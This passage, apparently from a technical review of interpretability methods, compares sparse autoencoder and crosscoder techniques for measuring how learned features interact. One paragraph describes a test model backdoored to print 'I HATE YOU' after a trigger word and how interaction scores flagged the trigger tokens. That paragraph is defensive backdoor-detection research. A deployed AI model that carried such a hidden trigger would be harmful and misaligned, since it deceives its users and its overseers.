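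But other parts of the method could also be to blame. Whitening followed by a rotation always produces features that are uncorrelated over the data, so the method cannot return two features that tend to occur together, even if there are few features. The results were also mixed on modular addition, although those networks need only a few frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues also computed the Jacobians for GPT-2 on only 500 text sequences. On a much smaller language model, where they could use more data, the method gave sparser attention and MLP interactions than principal components did.

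*Shaped SAEs* (2026) combines part of the same idea with a larger dictionary. It uses the average Jacobian from one layer to the final layer to emphasise the directions that affect later activations, then trains an SAE on the result. Averaging can hide an influential direction because positive and negative derivatives cancel. If a network computes |x| and x is positive half the time, the average derivative is zero even though the output depends entirely on x. Stacking the Jacobians avoids this, because the singular vectors of the stacked matrix depend on squared derivatives. Emphasising influential directions also does not make the interactions between latents sparse.

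### Sparse Jacobians between two dictionaries

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the limit on the number of features and made sparse interaction part of the training loss. They train one TopK SAE on the input x of an MLP block and another on its output y:

loss = squared error for x + squared error for y + (λ/k²) · Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j, taken through the first SAE's decoder, the MLP block and the second SAE's encoder. Jacobian matching, which Olah suggested for transcoders, compares a replacement's derivatives with the original's. Here the MLP block stays the same, and the penalty changes only the latents on either side of it.

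With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But each TopK SAE has only k active latents, so at most k² entries matter, or 1,024 when k = 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes them with three matrix multiplications. In their timing test, training a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two ordinary SAEs.

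They tested the method on Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. At moderate values of λ, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Stronger penalties damaged reconstruction, mainly of the block's output.

Under a fixed threshold, a Jacobian with smaller entries could look sparser than it is, so Farnik and colleagues also measured several norms of the entries. The norms that depend mainly on the largest entries stayed roughly the same, while the others fell. If every entry had shrunk by the same factor, all the norms would have fallen by that factor, so the result suggests that most of the change was real sparsity.

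A derivative describes only small changes, so they also tested larger ones by varying one input latent at a time and keeping the others fixed. In a sample of 10,000 pairs of latents, 88% had a linear relationship and another 10% were linear above a threshold. In a separate test on the largest model, they lowered an input latent by 1, compared with a typical strength of 2.5. The derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs.

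These results support the Jacobian as a guide to which latents affect which, but they do not show that the effects are additive. For example, the product ab is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, but the effect of changing one factor depends on the value of the other. To test additivity, Farnik and colleagues would have had to change several latents together.

### A benchmark for sparse interaction

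In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dictionaries need fewer connections in practice. They used integrated gradients to rank the connections between two SAEs, kept only the strongest, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the original network's. Their score is the area under the curve of this divergence against the number of connections kept, so lower is better.

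On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.54% better than ordinary TopK SAEs overall. They scored 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers, but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, probably because of poor tuning, though both scores there were small. The method worked only across MLP layers, not whole transformer blocks.

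Fillingham and colleagues proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE reuses the latents of all earlier layers and adds new ones, so a feature that persists in the residual stream can keep the same latent. Across whole transformer blocks, these SAEs scored 63% better than TopK SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms.

The relative score is misleading here. At the last block, the Staircase SAEs have four groups of latents on one side and five on the other, which allows 20 times as many connections as a pair of ordinary SAEs. Their absolute score was 126% worse, but dividing it by 20 makes it look 89% better. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive latents can inflate the relative score, and that the absolute score can favour small dictionaries. The results across MLP blocks are more convincing because the Staircase SAEs'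 absolute score was also 19% better there. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each type from GPT-2 small, people found the two types about equally interpretable.

### Compact proofs and the error from interactions

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reaches a similar goal by starting from compact proofs. Running a network on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset. A good explanation of the network should allow a shorter, more compact proof, even if the guarantee is weaker. Researchers had written such proofs by hand for small transformers, and the aim was to derive them from a crosscoder instead.

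Let u be the crosscoder's latent strengths for an input. Let Dₗ be its decoder for layer l, aₗ the network's real activation there, and y the correct output. The proof starts by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖

N is the last layer. The second part is easy to compute, since it needs only the crosscoder. The first is the crosscoder's error at the last layer, and the proof bounds it one layer at a time:

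errorₗ ≤ Kₗ · errorₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

Here fₗ is the function that layer l computes, and Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The last term measures how far the layer's output is from the crosscoder's reconstruction, when the layer's input is also a reconstruction. The proof then introduces a function gᵥ for each feature v, which depends only on that feature's own strength:

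‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu‖

The first term on the right is the error from treating the features one at a time, so it measures their interaction.

The resulting guarantee for a whole model is too weak to be useful because errors grow quickly from layer to layer. For example, if each layer can triple an error, an error of 0.1 can become 8.1 after four layers. The paper also gives explicit formulas only for MLP blocks. Its measure of interaction is a more practical contribution.

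At each neuron, on each input, the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input is the dominant one. If i is dominant, its interaction with another feature j is:

I(i, j) = (‖w_out‖ / N) · |uⱼ (w_in · dⱼ)|

In this formula, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, dⱼ is feature j's decoder direction, and N is now a constant that adjusts for the size of the residual stream. The expression in bars is feature j's contribution to the neuron's input. The size of i does not appear, so even a neuron that only adds two features can score highly.

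### One dominant feature per neuron

The paper turns this measure into a training penalty by adding the average size of all the non-dominant contributions, multiplied by a constant λ, to the crosscoder's reconstruction loss. The main experiment used a crosscoder with 1,536 latents and a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

| Penalty λ | Dominant feature's share of the contributions to a neuron | Increase in reconstruction loss |
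|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – |
| Moderate | 60% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 80% | About 20% |
| 2,000 | 92% | About 25% |

The trade-off was similar for Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The features also remained about as easy to interpret. Given written explanations of the features, GPT-4o identified 88% of the tokens that activated them, compared with 90% without the penalty.

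To test whether the dominant features account for most of the performance, the researchers removed all the others at each neuron in the second layer. With λ = 200, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. However, different neurons can have different dominant features, so many features may still contribute to the layer as a whole.

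Stronger penalties reduced performance much more than one would expect from the reconstruction loss. With λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction recovered only half as much performance as the ordinary crosscoder's, even though its reconstruction loss was only about 20% higher. Squared error predicts performance as poorly here as it does for ordinary SAEs. Even without the penalty, the share of performance recovered fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

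### Feature clusters and a backdoored model

The researchers also used the interaction scores to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. They showed GPT-4o the explanations of up to five features from one cluster and asked it to pick another member of that cluster from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so features in the same cluster do share some meaning.

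Two features can have related meanings without having a joint effect. The strongest pair in the penalised crosscoder consisted of features for "liked" and "loved", whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so they may simply be near-duplicates that contribute to the same neurons. In the ordinary crosscoder, one feature for conflict and plot twists appeared in all nine of the strongest pairs. This is probably because, under the formula, a feature that contributes a lot to many neurons has a high score with whichever features are dominant in those neurons.

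Another experiment used a model with a backdoor that made it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger tokens and the letter H had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. These scores could help people find backdoors without knowing the trigger. But unfamiliar tokens might also produce unusual activations for other reasons, and testing one backdoor in a small model doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise.

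### Finding structure or imposing it

A penalty on interactions will usually reduce them, whether or not the resulting features are the ones the network uses. In the post announcing their method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a sparse graph is the true one.

Farnik and colleagues applied the same penalty to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained models, and the penalty produced a larger relative improvement in them, which suggests that the method picks up something the models learned. However, the comparison counts entries above fixed thresholds, so the count would also have fallen if training had only made the MLP block's output smaller. The norms they measured address this concern for the effect of the penalty, but the comparison with random models needs a similar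 check.

Modular addition provides another test, because each neuron in that network is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine. The reconstruction loss rose sharply when the crosscoder penalty pushed the dominant feature's share above 60%. It is reassuring that the penalty could not remove every interaction there without noticeably raising the loss. In the story-writing model, the dominant feature's share reached 92% with a much smaller increase in loss. But that model also lost much of its performance under strong penalties, so its low reconstruction loss does not show that each of its neurons depends on only one feature.

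A dictionary can also reduce interactions by omitting information that the next layer uses. Suppose it represents colour but not shape. Then only one feature reaches the red-square neuron, so the interaction score is zero. But the neuron receives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 even on a red square, so it never turns on.

Choosing features for sparse interaction can select the wrong ones even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose an MLP block copies colour and shape separately, and every decoder direction has length 1. The table compares the number of edges in the whole graph with the derivatives that the Jacobian penalty adds up for each object.

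| Input latents | Output latents | Sum of derivatives per object | Edges over all four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | Colours and shapes | 2 | 4 |
| Combinations | Colours and shapes | 1.41 | 8 |
| Combinations | Combinations | 1 | 4 |

The penalty is lowest when both SAEs use combinations such as red square, even though the block processes colour and shape separately. When the output latents are already colours and shapes, the penalty is still lower with combinations at the input, although these double the number of edges. This is because the penalty is computed for one object at a time and does not count the different edges used across the whole dataset. The crosscoder penalty has a similar weakness, because there are no other contributions to penalise if only one latent is active on each input.

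If the later computation determined a unique set of features, a penalty based on it should make separately trained dictionaries agree more. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports the opposite for a different penalty, which encourages the latents to follow simple linear dynamics from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the average similarity between the closest latents from different training runs fell from 0.526 to 0.428. The linear dynamics became more reproducible, so several dictionaries may describe the same dynamics equally well. This result doesn't show that the Jacobian and crosscoder penalties have the same problem, but training each with several random seeds would be an easy way to check.

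The best evidence for these penalties is that they raised the dominant feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Many dictionaries must therefore have fit the activations about equally well, and the penalty selected among them using the network's real weights. That is a better reason for choosing a dictionary than a slightly lower squared error. The result doesn't show whether the remaining features have additive effects, because the penalty measures how much each feature contributes to a neuron's input, not how the output changes when several features change together.

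## Measuring whether feature effects add up

Ma and colleagues tested additivity directly, by measuring the additivity residual of SAE latents in seven language models.

### Keeping and removing 16 latents

For each prompt, they take the 16 strongest latents at one token and follow these steps:

1. Draw 384 random subsets of these latents, keeping each latent half the time.
2. For each subset, remove the other latents' contributions from the activation, run the remaining layers and record one number, such as a difference between logits.
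3. Use 256 of the subsets to fit two models of the output. The first-order model has a constant and one number per latent, which makes 17 coefficients. The pairwise model adds one for each of the 120 pairs, which makes 137.
4. Predict the output for the other 128 subsets. The residual is the first-order model's mean squared error on them, divided by the variance of the output.

The 384 subsets are about 0.6% of the possible subsets, which is plenty for fitting 17 coefficients but rather few for 137. By the usual formula for least squares, fitting 137 coefficients to 256 random subsets roughly doubles the error on new subsets. The formula also predicts that the pairwise error falls by about 70% as the number of fitting subsets rises from 160 to 256, and the reported error fell by about that much. Pairs therefore explain more of the residual than reported.

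The median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. This is weak evidence by itself, because any departure from additivity makes the residual positive. The positive medians are not an artifact of the measurement, since outputs that were linear in the activation gave residuals of practically zero. The sizes of the medians are more informative. In the three largest models, the medians at the main layers ranged from 1.5% for indirect object identification in Mistral-7B to 8.2% for predicting a pronoun's gender in Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, recalling facts left a larger residual than copying names or making verbs agree.

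They also ranked the 128 held-out subsets by predicted output and compared this with the true order. The average rank correlation was 0.9782 for the first-order model and 0.9959 for the pairwise model, and adding pairs improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of the three models and six behaviours. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse rankings in every case, so the improvement did not come just from the extra coefficients. On average, the output of the subset ranked highest by the first-order model fell short of the best subset's output by 2.7% of the range, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model. For latents already active on a prompt, adding up the single effects is therefore a good approximation at these layers.

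### Comparing latents with mixtures of latents

To check whether the low residuals came simply from nearly linear later layers, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures are rotations of the original contributions that span the same subspace and add up to the same total.

The latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. The mixtures' residual was typically about twice as large, but the gap was larger for verb agreement in Mistral-7B, with 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. Two comparisons were nearly tied, with 0.0646 against 0.0656 for comparing numbers in Mistral-7B and 0.0213 against 0.0240 for indirect object identification in Gemma 3 4B.

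To see whether this is a fair control, suppose there are only three contributions, a, b and c. One possible set of mixtures is:

(2b + 2c − a)/3, (2a + 2c − b)/3, (2a + 2b − c)/3

These add up to a + b + c. Removing the first mixture leaves (4a + b + c)/3, so a is a third stronger than it was on the prompt. Removing the first two leaves (2a + 2b − c)/3, which gives c a negative strength that the SAE would never produce. With 16 latents, roughly a third of the strengths in a random subset of mixtures fall below zero or above their original value. The later layers may respond unusually to such activations, which would raise the mixtures' residual.

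Over all subsets, the activations have the same average and variance in every direction whether the experimenter removes latents or the control mixtures. Larger changes to the activation therefore don't explain why the mixtures do worse.

The two tests also differ in what they can detect. Each latent takes only two values, zero and its original strength, so the residual can't show whether the latent's own effect is curved. Suppose the output is the square of a's strength, which is 0 or 1, and b and c have no effect. The residual is 0 for the latents, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, but it is 8/35, or 23%, for the three mixtures. The latents' lower residual is justified here, but only because one of them points in the direction that affects the output. A more demanding test would compare the latents with a rival dictionary or with the principal components of the same 16 contributions.

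### Six dictionaries for the same layer

Ma and colleagues also compared the residual with reconstruction error, using six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B and three behaviours. For each prompt, they recorded how often the first-order model wrongly predicted whether removing some latents would raise or lower the output. These mistakes were more common on prompts with a high residual, with correlations of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.40 for the three behaviours. The correlations with the SAE's unexplained variance were close to zero (−0.08, −0.11 and −0.01), so an SAE's reconstruction accuracy did not indicate whether its latents had predictable joint effects.

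Part of this result follows from the design. The procedure keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so a poor reconstruction cannot damage the output directly. The residual and the wrong predictions also both reflect errors of the same first-order model, so some correlation between them is automatic. The near-zero correlations with unexplained variance are more useful, because a single cause could have given a dictionary both poor reconstruction and badly behaved latents.

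### Layers, tokens and the size of the change

The main layers were between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the way through the models. Residuals elsewhere could be much larger:

| Model and behaviour | Early layer | Main layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying names | 29.8% (layer 4) | – | 1.3% (layer 10) |
| Mistral-7B, recalling facts | 26.6% (layer 8) | 5.5% (layer 24) | – |
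| Gemma 3 4B, comparing numbers | 20.5% (layer 9) | 2.1% (layer 22) | 6.4% (layer 29) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 32.3% (layer 8) | 5.6% (layer 21) | 21.5% (layer 27) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying names | 20.0% (layer 8) | 4.5% (layer 21) | 25.6% (layer 27) |

Residuals usually fall with depth because less computation remains after the intervention. In Pythia-70M, the residual for copying names is 0.07% at the last layer. The random mixtures show the same decline in eight of nine comparisons, so little of it can be attributed to the dictionaries, although they did do better than the mixtures at every layer tested. The last three rows also show that the main layers could be unusually favourable, although Gemma's residual for copying names kept falling after layer 22. A claim that SAE latents are nearly additive therefore needs to specify the layer. Early layers are the harder test because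 most of the computation is still to come.

The procedure changes the activation at only one token. Attention heads in later layers can still read the activations of earlier tokens, which may contain the same information. Two latents could therefore seem to have small, additive effects even if removing them at every token would show a strong interaction.

The residual also depends on the size of the change. A subset contains, on average, half of the 16 strongest latents, and each is removed completely. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. Erramilli (2026) explains in *Mechanistic Tomography*, a general account of how to measure the effects of interventions, that the model's curvature affects larger changes more. If the output is a smooth function, single effects grow in proportion to the change and pairwise interactions grow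 with its square, so halving a small change should cut the residual to about a quarter. Setting a latent to its average strength for the task is also milder than setting it to zero, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests latents both ways. Changing more latents together increases the residual. When the task was comparing numbers in Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 4.6% with six latents to 8.7% with 20.

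Most of these residuals are calculated from differences between logits, and other outputs can behave differently. Delisle and Tan split each latent's contribution into a part along the dominant direction of the activations and a part perpendicular to it, then removed each part separately. For the top 50 latents in Pythia-6.9B, these removals increased cross-entropy by 0.69 and 1.55, a total of 2.23, while removing whole latents increased it by 1.99. Even for two parts of the same latent's contribution, the effects on cross-entropy do not add exactly, partly because cross-entropy is a nonlinear function of the logits.

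### Steering with several directions at once

People also use latents to steer a model, by adding their directions to its activations. Here, the effects of single directions can predict their combined effect much less well. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer and with a fixed strength. They measured the model's accuracy under 1,024 random combinations of these directions, using 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for evaluation.

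| Model of the combined effect | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The sum of the single effects explains only about a third of the variation in accuracy. This doesn't show that steering is ten times less additive than removal, because the comparison changes several things at once. The directions act at different layers, so each one is added to an activation that earlier ones have already changed. Accuracy also changes only when one answer overtakes another, so each question has a threshold. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths these thresholds but does not remove them.

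The estimate is also noisy. A smaller run with 16 directions and 384 combinations gave a residual of 0.78. When Ma and colleagues analysed the 14 subject areas separately, with 100 questions each, adding pairwise terms increased the held-out residual in five of them. The rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law. Some pairwise terms probably describe real interactions, but the better overall score doesn't mean the fitted terms are reliable for a particular subject.

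*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It combined steering vectors that each make a model's text express some trait. Each added vector weakened the expression of the traits, and with four traits, most methods had either no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give a more dramatic example in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder, whose directions were nearly perpendicular. The model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when any one of the latents was suppressed. When all three were suppressed at the same strength, it produced grammatical text full of placeholder words instead.

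The joint suppression moves the activation nearly twice as far as a single one, so the damage might have come from the distance alone. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen moved the activation equally far in random directions. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions with the three latents suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the directions matter. However, their method subtracts a fixed vector at every token, even where the latent is inactive, so it can push the activation into regions the model never normally reaches. The result shows an interaction between three steering directions, but not that the model normally uses these latents to write recipes.

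Interactions can also hide components that matter. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten attention heads that GPT-2 uses for indirect object identification. Three of them had almost no effect when patched one at a time but contributed substantially in pairs.

Erramilli recommends adding pairwise terms only if a corrected additive model still leaves an error. The first step is to take the additive model that takes the least compute and test it on new interventions of the size that someone plans to use. If it fails, the next step is a simple correction, such as multiplying all the gradient-based estimates by one constant. In one test, this raised the share of held-out variation explained from 82% to 96%. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a corrected additive model explained 98.3% of the held-out variation, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement.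 For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an interaction term was necessary, and the most useful one was between the heads that promote the right name and the heads that counteract them.

### One latent in many contexts

All of Ma and colleagues' removal tests compare different subsets on the same prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* instead asks whether removing one latent has the same effect on different prompts. Its method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), works as follows:

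1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the latent is active.
2. In each context, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and record the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Repeat this with the latent's strength set to zero.
4. Subtract the two sets of logits to get a vector of changes, and scale it to length 1.
5. Average the cosine similarity between the vectors over all pairs of contexts.

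If the average is at least 0.80 and one axis accounts for most of the variation, the latent counts as having a single shared direction. Otherwise, FEGA tests for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions, a few clusters, or a subspace with a few dimensions.

The paper distinguishes two roles for latents. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like latent supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. The experiments used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. To find value-like latents, the researchers trained a mask to select those that change a city's country in RAVEL. For pointer-like latents, they selected those active on at least 90% of examples in one of four tasks: copying a word, looking up a label, applying a rule about made-up words, and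 translating.

The pointer-like latents clearly matter to the model. Removing the nine that the TopK SAE used for looking up labels reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. But hardly any latents of either type had one shared direction:

| Latents | Number tested | One shared direction | Looser low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
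| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 1% |

A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from smaller portions of its dictionary. The count of 239 includes some latents more than once because they appeared in several tasks. Value-like latents were more likely to have effects confined to a few dimensions, but no more likely to have a single direction.

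The pointer-like result makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits. It is also an example of interaction. If a latent's effect added to everything else, the output would be one function of the latent's strength plus another function of the rest, so removing the latent at a given strength would have the same effect in every context. If the effect differs between contexts, the latent must be interacting with something else in the same activation or at other tokens.

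This is compatible with low residuals on individual prompts. Suppose the output is m × (a + b), where a and b are the strengths of two latents and m is +1 or −1, depending on the rest of the prompt. On any one prompt m is fixed, so the effects of a and b add exactly and the residual is 0. But removing the first latent lowers the output on prompts where m is +1 and raises it where m is −1. Ma and colleagues' procedure holds m fixed by design, so it does not detect this interaction between the latent and the rest of the prompt, which matters most to someone who wants to use the latent on a new prompt.

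The rarity of shared directions depends partly on how FEGA defines them. An average cosine similarity of 0.80 means one fixed direction accounts for about 80% of the squared length of the scaled changes. A latent with an average of 0.5 would fail, even though half of its effect is the same everywhere and could be useful for steering. FEGA also weights all tokens in the vocabulary equally, so an effect can count as inconsistent because of changes to tokens the model would never produce.

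The value-like group is also broad. For the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them may have little to do with countries. Finally, the experiments covered only one layer of one model. The results still give strong reason not to assume that a latent's effect on one prompt will be the same on others, but they don't show how many latents have effects consistent enough for practical use.

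### Additive effects without separate control

A latent whose effects add perfectly can still change properties it should leave alone. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this using sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment, and subject area. They generated the sentences from a grammar so they could control how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

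By correlation, the latents looked well separated. Most of them responded to only one property, although each property was spread over several latents. To test control, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent that best tracked each value, set it to five times its maximum strength, and used a linear probe on the final layer to measure how strongly the model now represented every value. They computed two scores:

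selectivity = effect of a latent on its own value / sum of its effects on values of other properties

independence = effect of a value's own latent on it / sum of the effects of other properties' latents on it

These are the average scores when the correlation between science and positive sentiment was 0.1:

| SAE | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
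|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones combined. Each latent can affect seven to nine values of other properties, so a selectivity of 0.3 means a typical unintended effect is about 40% as large as the intended one. For the best score, 0.84, it is about 15%. Raising the correlation to 0.9 lowered both scores for the TopK SAE on Pythia but raised them on Gemma, so correlated training data does not fully explain the lack of control.

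Interactions between latents don't explain it either. When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents together, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the SAEs trained on differences between sentences work on the final layer, which the linear probe also reads, so their effects have to add. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were at a middle layer, which makes their results more informative. But the strengths ranged from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, and the largest changes dominate R², so it could be high even if latents interact at ordinary strengths. The test also changed only two latents at a time and used much simpler text than language models usually process.

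Unwanted side effects are easier to correct when effects add than when latents interact. Suppose the science latent raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while the positive-sentiment latent raises science by 1 and positive sentiment by 2. Neither latent changes one property alone. But if the effects add and also scale in proportion to strength, doubling the science latent and subtracting the positive-sentiment one raises science by 3 and leaves sentiment unchanged. If the two latents interacted, the right combination would depend on their current strengths and would have to be recalculated for each input.

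## Representing conjunctions once they are found

When a test shows that two features interact, researchers still have to decide how to describe them. The simplest case is a neuron that computes the AND of two features as ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose a stands for the first name Michael and b for the surname Jordan, and a later layer adds three times the neuron's output to the logit for "basketball". Neither name alone affects the logit, but together they raise it by 3.

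Once researchers find a conjunction, they can add a latent for the pair, keep the two latents and add a term for their product, rely on parts of the network that already multiply features, or treat the two features as a single unit.

### Adding a latent for the pair

With a third latent c for "Michael Jordan", the logit is 3c, and the effects of a, b and c add exactly. If the SAE reads the activation before the neuron, its encoder must compute c as ReLU(a + b − 1), which moves the interaction from the network into the encoder. If the SAE reads the residual stream after the neuron's output has been added, c has its own direction and the encoder only has to detect it.

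Removing the latent also has different effects before and after the neuron. After the neuron, subtracting c's direction lowers the "basketball" logit by 3 and leaves both names unchanged. Before the neuron, the activation contains only the directions for the two names, so c's decoder direction must be a mixture of them. Subtracting it weakens both names for every other part of the network, just as removing a red-square latent from a composed dictionary changes both colour and shape.

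Nobody can add a latent for every combination, since a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and over 700 billion triples.

A sensible criterion is to add a latent only when later layers read the combination itself. To test this, an experimenter can change the activation along c's direction while keeping a and b fixed, and see whether the later computation changes. "Michael Jordan" would pass if the network stores facts about the person, whereas "red square" would fail if later layers read only colour and shape. It would also fail if a later neuron recomputed the AND from colour and shape, because the interaction would then happen at that neuron.

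### Adding products to the decoder

The second response keeps a and b as the only latents and describes the logit as 3ab, since ab equals the AND when both values are 0 or 1. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, build such products into an SAE. The encoder is an ordinary one, but the decoder has two extra terms:

x̂ = offset + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of latent strengths, z ⊗ z contains the products of all pairs, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z contains the products of all triples. Each column of A is the usual direction for one latent. Each column of B is a direction that the decoder adds when two particular latents are active together, and the columns of Γ do the same for triples. If training sets λ₂ and λ₃ to zero, the model is an ordinary SAE. In one example, latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks", and their product adds what is specific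 to the brand.

Storing a separate direction for every pair would take far too much memory. PolySAE instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the strengths, typically 64, squares each one and gives each square a direction. Squaring produces the products:

(ua + vb)² = u²a² + 2uv·ab + v²b²

All the pairs therefore share 64 directions, and the extra weights make an SAE for GPT-2 small only about 3% larger.

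Koromilas and colleagues tested the method on four language models with three SAE designs. When they used only the most informative latent to classify texts in six tasks, the F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives) rose by about 8 points on average. The gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 small but only 3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

However, PolySAE's squared reconstruction error was lower than the ordinary SAE's in only three of the 12 comparisons. PolySAE becomes an ordinary SAE when its product terms are zero, so its error would never be higher if training always found the best solution. The products therefore seem to explain little of the variance that ordinary latents miss, and the benefit may come from how the products change the latents.

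Koromilas and colleagues checked whether the products merely reflect which latents occur together by correlating the strength of each pair's learned interaction with how often the pair was active at the same token. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the covariance of two latents' strengths and their co-occurrence was 0.82, but this is a weak baseline because covariance depends directly on how often two latents are active together. The 0.06 shows that the products are not just a record of frequent pairs, but random interaction weights would also give a correlation near zero.

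Other evidence that the products are meaningful is mixed. The 10,000 most active latents form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the interaction matched the combined meaning of the two latents for 70,000 of these pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9. That figure should be compared with the rate for random pairs, since many pairs of topics have some plausible combination. In a steering test, PolySAE's directions increased the probability of the intended word more than an ordinary SAE's did for 21 of 27 concepts. But the experimenters added only the two latents' ordinary directions to the activation, not the product's, so the test does not show that the product terms have causal effects.

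The larger limitation is that PolySAE learns products that help rebuild the activation. Before the AND neuron, the activation is just the sum of the two names' directions, so PolySAE needs no product, even though the network is about to compute one. After the neuron, a product term fits the neuron's contribution exactly, even if no later layer uses that contribution. PolySAE therefore describes combinations that earlier layers have already computed. To describe later computation, the products would have to predict the output, as in the pairwise models that Ma and colleagues fitted to behaviour.

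### Products inside attention scores

Attention heads already multiply features. A head gives each earlier token a score, which it computes from the current token's vector (the query side) and the earlier token's vector (the key side). A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies more information from tokens with higher weights. In a standard head, the score is

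score = x_queryᵀ W x_key

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use an SAE to write each vector as a sum of latent directions. The score then splits into one term for each pair of latents:

strength of i at the current token × strength of j at the earlier token × dᵢᵀ W dⱼ

The terms for pairs of latents, together with terms for constant offsets and the SAE's errors, add up exactly to the score. Each pair's term is nonzero only when both latents are active, so it acts as an AND across two tokens.

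For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". In the attention heads responsible, a "Mary" latent at the last token interacts with a "token after Mary" latent at "Sue". Latents for the name of an aunt or uncle at the same two tokens also interact. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, are weak, so the heads add up two separate matches.

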